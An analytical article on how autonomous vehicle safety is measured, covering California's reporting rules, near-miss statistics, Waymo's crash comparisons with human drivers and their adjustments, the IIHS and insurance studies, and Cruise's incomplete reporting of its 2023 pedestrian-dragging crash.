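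The disengagement rate may be a poor measure of progress. In 2018 and 2019, Zoox had about 600 disengagements per million miles and Waymo had about 100. By 2025, Zoox's rate had fallen to 16, but Waymo's had fallen only to 52. If a company gives its test cars harder tasks as the software improves, the software can get much better without the rate falling much.

Comparing a company's own rates over time avoids some of these problems. Nuro's disengagement rate more than tripled in a year, and Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes Uber's attempt to limit its legal liability, treated this as a sign that the cars were not ready. That may be right, but Nuro was also preparing for a service in San Francisco with a new vehicle, so it may have changed its routes, equipment or instructions to drivers. The increase is a good reason to ask Nuro what happened, but it doesn't measure how much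 more dangerous the software became.

### What companies must report now

California dropped disengagement reports when its new autonomous vehicle regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. The DMV accepted the industry's argument that many takeovers are routine and unrelated to any failure. Companies testing with a safety driver now report only takeovers caused by a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies testing driverless cars report immobilisations, in which a car gets stuck on the road. Monthly reporting began on 26 August, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

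The new count should include fewer trivial events, but it still depends on each company's judgement. If a car misjudges a gap and the test driver brakes, the company has to decide whether the software malfunctioned or just drove badly. The DMV's December 2025 draft rules closed one loophole by requiring companies to report failures even if a simulation predicted that nothing would have happened.

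Test fleets must also report hard braking. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) and brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The DMV chose these limits so that companies wouldn't have to report harmless or sensible braking, but the limits also exclude an emergency stop for a child on a 25 mph street.

Dividing reported hard braking by total miles can mislead outsiders. Companies report miles on all roads but hard braking only on faster ones, so a fleet that mostly uses slow streets will appear to brake hard less often. Commercial services such as Waymo's taxis don't have to file braking reports at all.

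### Measuring a near miss

A braking report includes the distance to the object the car braked for and the closing speed, which is how fast the gap was shrinking. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind a stationary van and approaching at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of two seconds. When two road users' paths cross, researchers also use the time between one leaving the shared space and the other arriving, as *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) explains.

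Researchers often treat a time to collision below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. But many such events end safely, and *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on which threshold marks danger. The paper describes measures like time to collision as reliable for ranking situations by severity but unreliable for estimating absolute risk.

Hard braking has a similar weakness. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by cars using Google's navigation with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Stretches of road with hard braking outnumbered those with crash data by 18 to one, and stretches with more hard braking had more crashes. The relationship was much stronger in Virginia (a coefficient of 0.23) than in California (0.02). If the researchers used natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate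 was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California.

A method of estimating crashes from hard braking that works in one state could therefore fail in another, even though people are driving in both. The study also compares roads rather than drivers, so while frequent hard braking may indicate that a freeway merge is dangerous, it doesn't show that a driver who brakes hard more often than others at that merge is more likely to crash.

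### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate crashes without a fixed conversion rate. It is a branch of statistics for events more extreme than any in the data, such as a flood higher than any on record. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) cites a 2006 study of right-angle crashes at junctions as an early use in road safety.

The analyst first chooses a threshold *u*, such as a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, and keeps only the encounters that fall below it. The next step is to fit a curve to how far below it they fall. The curve has a scale σ, which describes how spread out the near misses are, and a shape ξ, which describes how quickly the most extreme ones die out. A crash is an encounter in which the time to collision reaches zero, so the probability that an encounter below the threshold ends in a crash is

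*R* = (1 + ξ*u*/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Multiplying *R* by the number of these encounters gives the expected number of crashes. With *u* at 1.5 seconds and σ at 0.5, 10,000 near misses would give these predictions:

| Shape ξ | Predicted crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39 |
| −0.30 | 4.6 |
| −0.35 | 0 |

In the last row, the fitted curve ends before the time to collision reaches zero, which implies that crashes are impossible. In practice, σ would usually change along with ξ, which would reduce the differences, but a small change in the curve can still change the prediction enormously. The result also depends heavily on which near-miss measure the analyst uses, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

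The method's key assumption is that crashes lie on the same continuum as near misses. The same process that reduces the time to collision from 1.5 seconds to half a second must also occasionally reduce it to zero. If crashes have a different cause, near misses contain no information about them.

### Testing the predictions against real crashes

The method has had some success with human drivers. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied it to a 250,000 km field test and got estimates that were reasonable when compared with rear-end crash statistics.

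In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) made a more detailed comparison at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. They simulated a morning rush hour five times at each junction, using a driver model trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded traffic. They then predicted yearly crashes from the simulated near misses and compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023.

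All five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the real crash rates. At the junction with the most crashes, the predicted rate was 4.25 crashes a year and the real rate was 2.67. The same procedure gave no usable predictions with a standard rule-based driver model that the researchers had not adjusted to the junctions.

This support is weaker than it sounds, because the five junctions had only 17 crashes between them in three years, so the intervals are very wide. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals, with an average error of 0.83 crashes a year, compared with 0.61 for the near-miss method. The researchers also scaled up from the rush hour to every hour of the year, as if traffic were just as heavy at night, so some of the agreement may be luck.

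The predictions were also sensitive to how the simulated data were combined. Combining the five simulated hours before fitting the curve, instead of fitting each hour and averaging the results, lowered the prediction for one junction from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. Only three of the five predictions were then within the intervals.

### Why a machine's near misses may be different

The simulated drivers in Leeds also crashed, far more often than their near misses implied. At the junction where the near misses predicted about four crashes a year, the simulated cars crashed 27 times in five hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year. Liu, Prato and Markkula think the model had learned how people get into and out of conflicts but was trained on too few crashes to learn how people cause them. The model was built to simulate traffic, not to drive a real car, but it shows that software can have realistic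 near misses and still crash for quite different reasons than people do.

A self-driving system could have 80% fewer near misses than people and still crash as often, if each near miss were five times as likely to become a crash. But a computer that reacts quickly and brakes precisely might often get close to other vehicles without much danger, so applying the human ratio of crashes to near misses would overestimate its crashes. A system that brakes hard for harmless objects would also have an alarming number of braking events, although its main risk might be being hit from behind.

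Failing to notice a hazard is a more serious problem for the method. People look away from the road for different lengths of time. Usually they look back early enough, sometimes they have to brake hard, and occasionally they crash, so human inattention produces roughly the continuum that extreme value theory needs. Software that doesn't recognise an object may never brake for it, so a car could drive a million miles with hardly any near misses and then hit the first such object in its path at full speed.

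Some software failures develop gradually. If rain makes a system detect pedestrians at 40 metres instead of 80, it will brake later and harder, and the resulting near misses should give some warning. The method should also work better for conflicts that other drivers cause, since human mistakes still produce those. It is least reliable for hazards the system misses completely.

The car's own records may not reveal such failures either. If a car never detects a pedestrian who jumps out of its way, it has no distance or closing speed to record. Roadside cameras could record the encounter. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes studies that estimate crash risk from near misses filmed by drones and fixed cameras.

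Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes. Near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. A developer with a large fleet could test the second condition as it would test a simulator, by comparing the crashes predicted from near misses with those that later occur. Waymo's cars have been in enough injury crashes for this comparison, but too few fatal ones.

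### Tracking one system over time

Takeovers and near misses are most useful for comparing a system with its own earlier record. Even after 30 million miles, a 50% rise in Waymo's injury-crash rate could easily go unnoticed in crash counts. But if an update raised a fleet's rate of hard braking from 100 to 150 events per million miles, a test at the usual 5% level would detect the change more than 99% of the time after one million miles. Waymo's fleet drives that far in a day or two.

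The comparison works only if the fleet keeps the same mix of roads, hours and weather and the same definition of an event. In *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Åsljung proposes using extreme value theory to monitor cars already on the road. In a hypothetical development case, this exposed the public to an unsafe function far less than waiting to count the actual events would have. An early warning can be useful even if the predicted number of crashes is wrong, since its purpose is to make engineers investigate.

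Individual events can also lead engineers to a fault. The DMV's draft rules list "no recognized object" as a possible trigger for hard braking, so several such events at one junction could reveal that the car is reacting to something that isn't there. Waymo's school-bus fault might not have caused any hard braking or low times to collision. To find faults like that, developers also need to count breaches of traffic law. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue notices of noncompliance for these breaches, and the notices don't depend on the car detecting its own mistake.

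An increase in any of these counts is a good reason to investigate a release or withdraw it. A decrease is weaker evidence of improvement, because the software may instead be braking too little or missing more hazards. Regulators should be especially careful about setting a target for hard braking, since a developer could meet it by making the car brake more gently when it ought to stop.

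## Comparing crash records on public roads

A fleet that has driven far enough has its own crash record. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number human drivers would average over the same distance in the same places.

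| Outcome | Human drivers would average | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance can't explain these differences. Even with only three crashes in the first row, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. But the human figures come from police records and Waymo's come mostly from its own reports to NHTSA, so the two may not measure the same things. Making them comparable, which is called data alignment, takes several adjustments, some of which change the result a great deal.

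### What counts as a crash

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated systems. Until June 2025, these included any contact that caused damage, however slight. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, and few people would call the police about such a minor collision.

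In the IIHS study of July 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in 50 million miles on public roads between 2021 and 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate when Teoh and colleagues counted only the 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, but it would have been 83% higher if they had counted all 372.

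Counting only crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed doesn't avoid such judgements, as Jang (2026) shows in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. In the federal reports, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. Automated cars were usually the ones that got hit, often while standing still, so damage alone doesn't explain the difference. A company may tow a car because a light knock has disabled a sensor, whereas a person would drive home. When Jang counted every tow, backing crashes made up ten times as large a share of automated cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, but no backing crashes were left when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

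Airbag deployments and injuries are better criteria because they mean much the same whoever is driving, and Waymo bases its main comparisons on them. It counts a crash only if something touched its car and the car wasn't parked, which matches how police records treat human-driven vehicles. This leaves out, for example, a collision between two other cars that swerved around a stopped Waymo. The human benchmark leaves out equivalent crashes too, but if robotaxis provoke more of them than human drivers do, the comparison won't show it.

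Since June 2025, companies have not had to report injury-free crashes with $1,000 of damage or less unless the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. No database of human drivers' crashes has this lopsided rule, so Waymo stopped making comparisons that combine crashes of every severity, according to its data release notes. Waymo (2025) calls the benchmark for those comparisons its least trustworthy. The new rule shouldn't affect the figures for injuries or airbags, because companies must still report those crashes.

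### Crashes that nobody reports

NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68 to get its benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction, the benchmark would be 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

Some correction is fair because Waymo must report any alleged injury, even if no police officer attends. But the 32% is a national estimate based on police and insurance data and a telephone survey, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. If people in its service areas report more injuries than Americans in general, the true reduction is between 74% and 82%.

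Waymo doesn't correct the airbag or serious-injury benchmarks for underreporting. People probably fail to report a few of those crashes too, which would make its reductions slightly too small. But the serious-injury reduction could also be too large, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, which it has to request, and marks a case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by the time of publication. Only three serious-injury crashes are confirmed, and if six more turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 84% instead of 95%. To judge the figure, an outsider would need to know how many cases are still unknown.

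### Counting vehicles or counting crashes

Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company's crash record is like a single driver's, because it counts the company's own cars that crash and the miles its whole fleet drove. The matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile, which in this example is twice the number of crashes per mile.

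In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first figure would make a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers appear to crash nearly 1.8 times as often. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes instead of vehicles.

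Counting injured people per mile causes a different problem, because the rate falls as a fleet grows even if the cars drive no better. In a larger fleet, more of the crashes involve two of the fleet's own cars. Both cars' miles count towards the total, but the injured people count only once.

### Matching the roads and neighbourhoods

Waymo excludes freeway driving from both its own crash rate and the human benchmark. If people drove 40% of their miles on freeways and crashed half as often per mile there as on other roads, including freeways would lower the human benchmark by 20% and make cars that drive only on city streets look worse than they are.

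Crash rates also vary within a city. Robotaxis drive mostly in dense districts, where their passengers are and where people crash more often. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and two in the suburbs. People who drive the same distance in each average four. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 5.2.

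Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into cells of about half a square mile and weighting each cell's human crash rate according to how much Waymo's cars drive there. With data up to July 2024, this raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag deployments, 22% for police-reported crashes and 29% for injuries.

The method can't correct for differences within a cell, which may contain both a fast main road and a quiet back street. If Waymo's cars use the back street more than human drivers do, the benchmark is too high. This concern is reasonable because 48% of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. San Francisco's many slow streets may account for part of the difference, and the speed limit was missing for nearly a quarter of the human crashes. Nobody has published miles driven by speed limit for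 both groups, so nobody can say how much correcting for this would change the benchmark.

### What the RAVE checklist asks for

These adjustments leave researchers many choices, and a company could make each one in its own favour. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out fifteen recommendations for studies that compare an automated fleet's crash record with a human benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Four of the fifteen authors worked for Waymo, two for its former competitor Cruise and one for Torc Robotics. The others came from insurers, universities and research institutes.

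The checklist requires researchers to account for differences in crash reporting and to use matching units, so that they don't compare a count of vehicles with a count of crashes. They must name their data sources and dates, state whether a human was supervising the cars, and describe their method well enough for someone with the same data to repeat it. When they can't tell which choice is most accurate, they should make the one less favourable to the automated system. If they draw conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones, they must explain the limits of those conclusions.

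Scanlon and colleagues also recommend reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash where the benchmark is 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where the benchmark is 250,000. Both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. Tesla's advertised figures for supervised driving use miles per collision.

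Adjusting for differences in where and when the cars drive and naming the system being evaluated are both only "recommended". A study could therefore meet every requirement without correcting for the mix of roads, and that omission can make a system look much safer than it is. An outsider should treat both as essential.

Waymo has published an assessment of its own research against the checklist, which it says is being developed into an international standard. ISO describes a document of best practices for such studies that excludes ethics, predictions made before deployment, and outcomes other than crashes. A company could therefore follow it without reporting cases where its cars passed stopped school buses but didn't crash.

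### The IIHS count

The IIHS researchers allowed for unreported crashes by removing the automated cars' minor crashes, whereas Waymo had raised the human rate. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that didn't happen on a public road, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving, and another two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

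That left 736 crashes. The three researchers read the company's description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. At least two researchers had to agree on an answer, and all three discussed the cases where no two agreed. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, which together made up 22% of the total.

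Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, 25 of them a definite "yes". Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% below the human rate of 4.06, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Counting only the 25 definite cases would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate. Waymo's miles were divided among the cities differently from the human miles, but recalculating the human rate with Waymo's mix of cities only changes the difference from 68% to 67%.

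Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against the federal forms, which often record whether the police were involved. The police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the "no" crashes. The researchers took this as a sign that their count was, if anything, too high. But the "no" group was so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and a count based on police involvement would put Waymo's rate 59% below the human one. The 59% is probably too low, because officers may attend a minor bump when the car has no driver, and they don't always file a report. Still, the difference shows that the 68% reduction based on the researchers' count depends partly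 on judgement.

The descriptions are another weak point, because the companies write them. Jang had a language model classify similar federal reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven from the descriptions. Human readers may do better, but they see the same wording. Where the form named a police agency, the model still classified 46% of the crashes as not reportable because their descriptions didn't mention the police.

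### Why the city results differ

The IIHS and Waymo results are close overall but differ in individual cities. The table shows how much lower Waymo's crash rate was than the human rate.

| City | IIHS, police-reportable crashes | IIHS, injury crashes | Waymo, injury crashes to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 35% | 76% | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 77% | 65% |
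| Austin | 4% higher | no Waymo crashes | 84% |
| All cities | 68% | 81% | 82% |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the independent study's results are slightly more favourable to Waymo than the company's own figures. The IIHS injury results for single cities are based on seven or fewer crashes, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Much of the San Francisco gap comes from comparing different kinds of crash. The 35% covers all police-reportable crashes, while the 90% covers only crashes with injuries. Waymo explains in its release notes that police records in California systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. The IIHS data fit this explanation. About 53% of the human crashes recorded in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. If San Francisco had Phoenix's proportion, its human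 crash rate would be about 4.4 per million miles instead of 2.4, and Waymo's rate would be 65% lower. But Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting ($300 instead of $1,000), and the proportion in Los Angeles is 43%, so missing records in California can't be the whole explanation.

For injury crashes alone, the reductions are 76% in the IIHS study and 90% in Waymo's. The remaining difference comes mainly from the human benchmark, which is 1.27 crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark falls to about 4.6. The rest of the gap between the benchmarks is probably due to the areas they cover. IIHS used the whole urban region, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive, which were mostly in the city itself during the years IIHS studied.

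Crashes are more frequent on crowded city streets, but a benchmark more than three times as high is a large difference. Comparing Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, with the IIHS benchmark gives a reduction of only 47%. That understates the reduction, because it compares city driving with mostly suburban driving and ignores unreported injuries. The true figure is probably much closer to 90%, but the San Francisco result depends more on the choice of benchmark than the others do.

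There is no real disagreement in Austin. By the end of 2024 Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there and had two police-reportable crashes. That made its crash rate 4% higher than the human rate, but one crash fewer would have made it 48% lower. With so few crashes, its true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and had about 11 injury crashes. Human drivers would have averaged 68 over the same distance.

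### Being hit from behind

Waymo's advantage is much smaller in front-to-rear crashes. Its cars had 88 with a reported injury, 48% fewer than the 169 that human drivers would average. They had 41% fewer front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed. At intersections, they had only 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would average 404. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'.

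A driver can avoid running into the car ahead by keeping a safe distance, but can do much less about the car behind. IIHS counted these two kinds of crash separately. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human-driven cars did (only two crashes), and were hit from behind 40% less often (13 crashes). The 40% reduction could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

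If Waymo's cars often braked unexpectedly, we might expect other drivers to rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars, and there is no sign of that. But a cautious car could avoid some rear impacts and cause others by braking unexpectedly, and the total number of rear impacts wouldn't show this.

Jang studied the same issue without using mileage. Every rear-end crash between two vehicles has one that strikes and one that is struck, so among human drivers the ratio is one to one. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars from all companies, the driverless car struck the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck. This method assumes that how often a car is struck depends only on how much it drives. Abrupt braking would cause driverless cars to be struck more often for the same amount of driving, making them look safer than they are.

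Jang saw no evidence of such a bias, because the driverless cars were standing still less often than human-driven cars when they were hit (52% of the time, compared with 65%). This isn't very reassuring, since a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the car behind hits it. Data on how hard the cars were braking in the seconds before each impact would be more useful.

### Insurance claims

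Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records or on a company's description of a crash. A study of Waymo's first 3.8 million driverless miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. The later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were almost as large in comparison with people driving newer cars.

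These were liability claims, which people make when they think the other side was responsible. A driver who runs into the back of a Waymo is unlikely to make one, so the claims leave out most of the crashes in which Waymo's advantage is smallest. This probably explains why the reduction in injury claims is larger than the 82% reduction in all injury crashes. Claims are good evidence about the harm Waymo has to pay for, but they could miss crashes that its cars help cause without being legally at fault.

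The studies aren't fully independent, since Waymo's researchers worked on them with Swiss Re. People may be more willing to file claims against a large company than against an individual driver, which would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

### A less favourable study

A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding had more mixed results. They compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar conditions. In most conditions, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash. But their odds of crashing were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as high when turning, according to Jang's summary of the study.

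Abdel-Aty and Ding had data on crashes but not on miles driven, so their results don't mean that a driverless car is five times as likely to crash at dusk as a person is. A system could have a high figure for dusk because it drives a lot then or because it crashes very little at other times. Their data also combined driver assistance with automated driving, and cars under human supervision with driverless ones.

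For turns, newer evidence from driverless cars suggests the opposite. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's 96% reduction at intersections, which does take mileage into account, agrees with this. The result for dawn and dusk is harder to dismiss because IIHS grouped those hours with daylight, and human mileage by hour isn't available for Waymo's cities. Low sun and fading light can impair a camera's view, so the result is worth checking in Waymo's own data.

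### Can we trust a company's own study?

Waymo's researchers chose the benchmarks, wrote the papers and designed the location weighting. Waymo says that journals have peer-reviewed its methods, and that it publishes its mileage and identifies each crash so that others can repeat the calculations. After two outside readers, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, contacted the company in 2024, it reviewed crashes with injuries of unknown severity and added four that it had left out of its results.

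In the same update, Waymo introduced the location weighting, which raised the human injury benchmark by 29%. Both changes had good reasons, but the weighting helped Waymo much more than the other change hurt it. Waymo still publishes the unweighted comparison in its data files, so anyone who distrusts the weighting can leave it out.

The strongest reply is that IIHS reached a similar result with a different method. IIHS is independent of Waymo, though two of its researchers helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo's staff, and it had to use Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. But for an average crash record to look like a 68% reduction, Waymo would need to have reported three times as many miles as its cars drove. IIHS couldn't make the same comparison for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

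### Do empty cars explain the low injury rate?

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty. Nobody was hurt in 81% of the crashes involving an empty Waymo, compared with 55% of the crashes involving an occupied one.

Jang estimated the size of this effect for driverless cars from all companies. In his data, 28% of their crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. For occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. If Waymo's injury rate rose by the same proportion with every car occupied, it would be about 1.04 per million miles instead of 0.67, still 72% below the human benchmark. The estimate is rough because cars carrying passengers may use different roads at different times from cars driving to a pickup.

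Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and its reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%. This is convincing evidence that its cars have fewer violent crashes. Waymo also points out that its injury figures include people outside its cars.

Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury may itself be a benefit, unless robotaxis greatly increase traffic. Suppose every mile with a passenger required another mile with the car empty. At Waymo's reported rate, the two miles together would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than one mile driven by a person.

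### Who else is helping to drive?

The crash record measures the combined performance of the software and the remote workers who answer its requests for information. This combination is the right thing to measure for a city deciding whether to allow the service, because the cars operate with that help. Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with the industry's best practices. But the record contains little evidence of what happens when help is slow to arrive, as in the San Francisco power cut, because such delays occur in only a tiny part of the total hours.

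### Is the human benchmark too easy?

IIHS considers it equally legitimate to compare the cars with how people actually drive, including when they are drunk or distracted, and with how well they could drive. No city records a crash rate for sober, attentive people, but to match Waymo's injury rate, they would need 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver. In the national video study that Goodall used, sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers had only a third fewer crashes of all kinds. Their advantage in injury crashes may well be larger, since alcohol and speed make crashes worse, but it would have to be much larger to reach 82%.

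### Combining the pessimistic assumptions

Waymo would still have a large advantage if only one of these objections were right, but several could be right at once. The table starts with Waymo's published injury rates and adds one pessimistic assumption at a time.

| Assumption added | Human rate | Waymo's rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| People report every injury crash to the police | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
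| Waymo's streets are no more dangerous than the city average | 1.99 | 0.67 | 66% |
| Every Waymo has someone inside | 1.99 | 1.04 | 47% |
| All human drivers are sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 1.33 | 1.04 | 21% |

The first two assumptions are almost certainly wrong, because people leave some injury crashes unreported and robotaxis work in busier districts. The others rely on rough figures from older or broader data, and the last one uses a benchmark that few real drivers meet. Waymo's cars still do better in every row, which is strong evidence that they have fewer injury crashes than the people driving around them, though the size of the advantage is much less certain.

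### Whom the record covers

The record is most useful to people in Waymo's five service areas, who have good evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries on ordinary streets than the average driver would. The evidence for cyclists became clear only recently. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists. That rate was slightly above the human rate, but the interval ranged from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. By June 2026, the cars had nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 for human drivers over the same distance.

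Airbags inflate in the Waymo itself 95% less often than in human-driven cars, which is the relevant figure for a passenger. An insurer can use the claims and crash rates to set prices where Waymo already operates, but has weaker evidence for a new city. Nobody can yet use the record to compare deaths or freeway driving.

One company's crash record isn't evidence about other companies' cars. In 2023 both Waymo and Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compares the two with human-driven ride-hailing in the city, using about a million miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark, and Cruise's was well above it. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

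Studies of "driverless cars" in general can hide this difference. On the federal form, Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with "none" as the operator, and all but one were Waymo's. A researcher who used that entry to identify driverless cars would be studying almost only Waymo's crashes and would miss Cruise, whose cars crashed more often than human drivers.

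## Making the evidence checkable by people who did not produce it

Cruise lost its California permit in October 2023 because of a single crash and the company's account of it. People may doubt a developer's evidence even when it is accurate, because the developer chooses the tests, holds the logs and profits from a favourable result.

Suppose an outsider thinks a car is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and then reads a favourable report. If safe cars get such a report 90% of the time and unsafe cars 10% of the time, the outsider should be 90% sure that the car is safe. But if the developer can pick which results to publish, even an unsafe car might get a favourable report 60% of the time. The outsider should then be only 60% sure. Every figure in the report may be correct, but the outsider doesn't know which results the developer left out.

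### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. IoT World Today quotes a finding that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

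The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise's managers set out to correct this, and they were right that the Nissan had hit the woman first, but the video they showed journalists stopped just before the Cruise car reached her. An engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the car had dragged her, and more than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials that day. These details come from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned and later made public (Cruise, 2024).

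Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed NHTSA, California's DMV and the mayor's office. They meant to play a 45-second recording and let the "video speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept officials at all three meetings from seeing it clearly. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the part of the video showing the dragging failed to play for NHTSA. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although NHTSA required details of what happened after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash.

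The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars the following month, as Fortune (2024) reports. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the case if Cruise breaks its terms within three years. Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to The Robot Report. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM gave growing competition and the cost of expanding as its reasons.

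Crash statistics would hardly have shown what was alarming about this case. Cruise described it as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about 1.7 pedestrian-injury crashes over that distance. Most crash counts also record only the worst injury, so if the first impacts had already injured the woman seriously, the dragging would not have changed the count. Regulators could learn of the dragging only from the video or an honest description.

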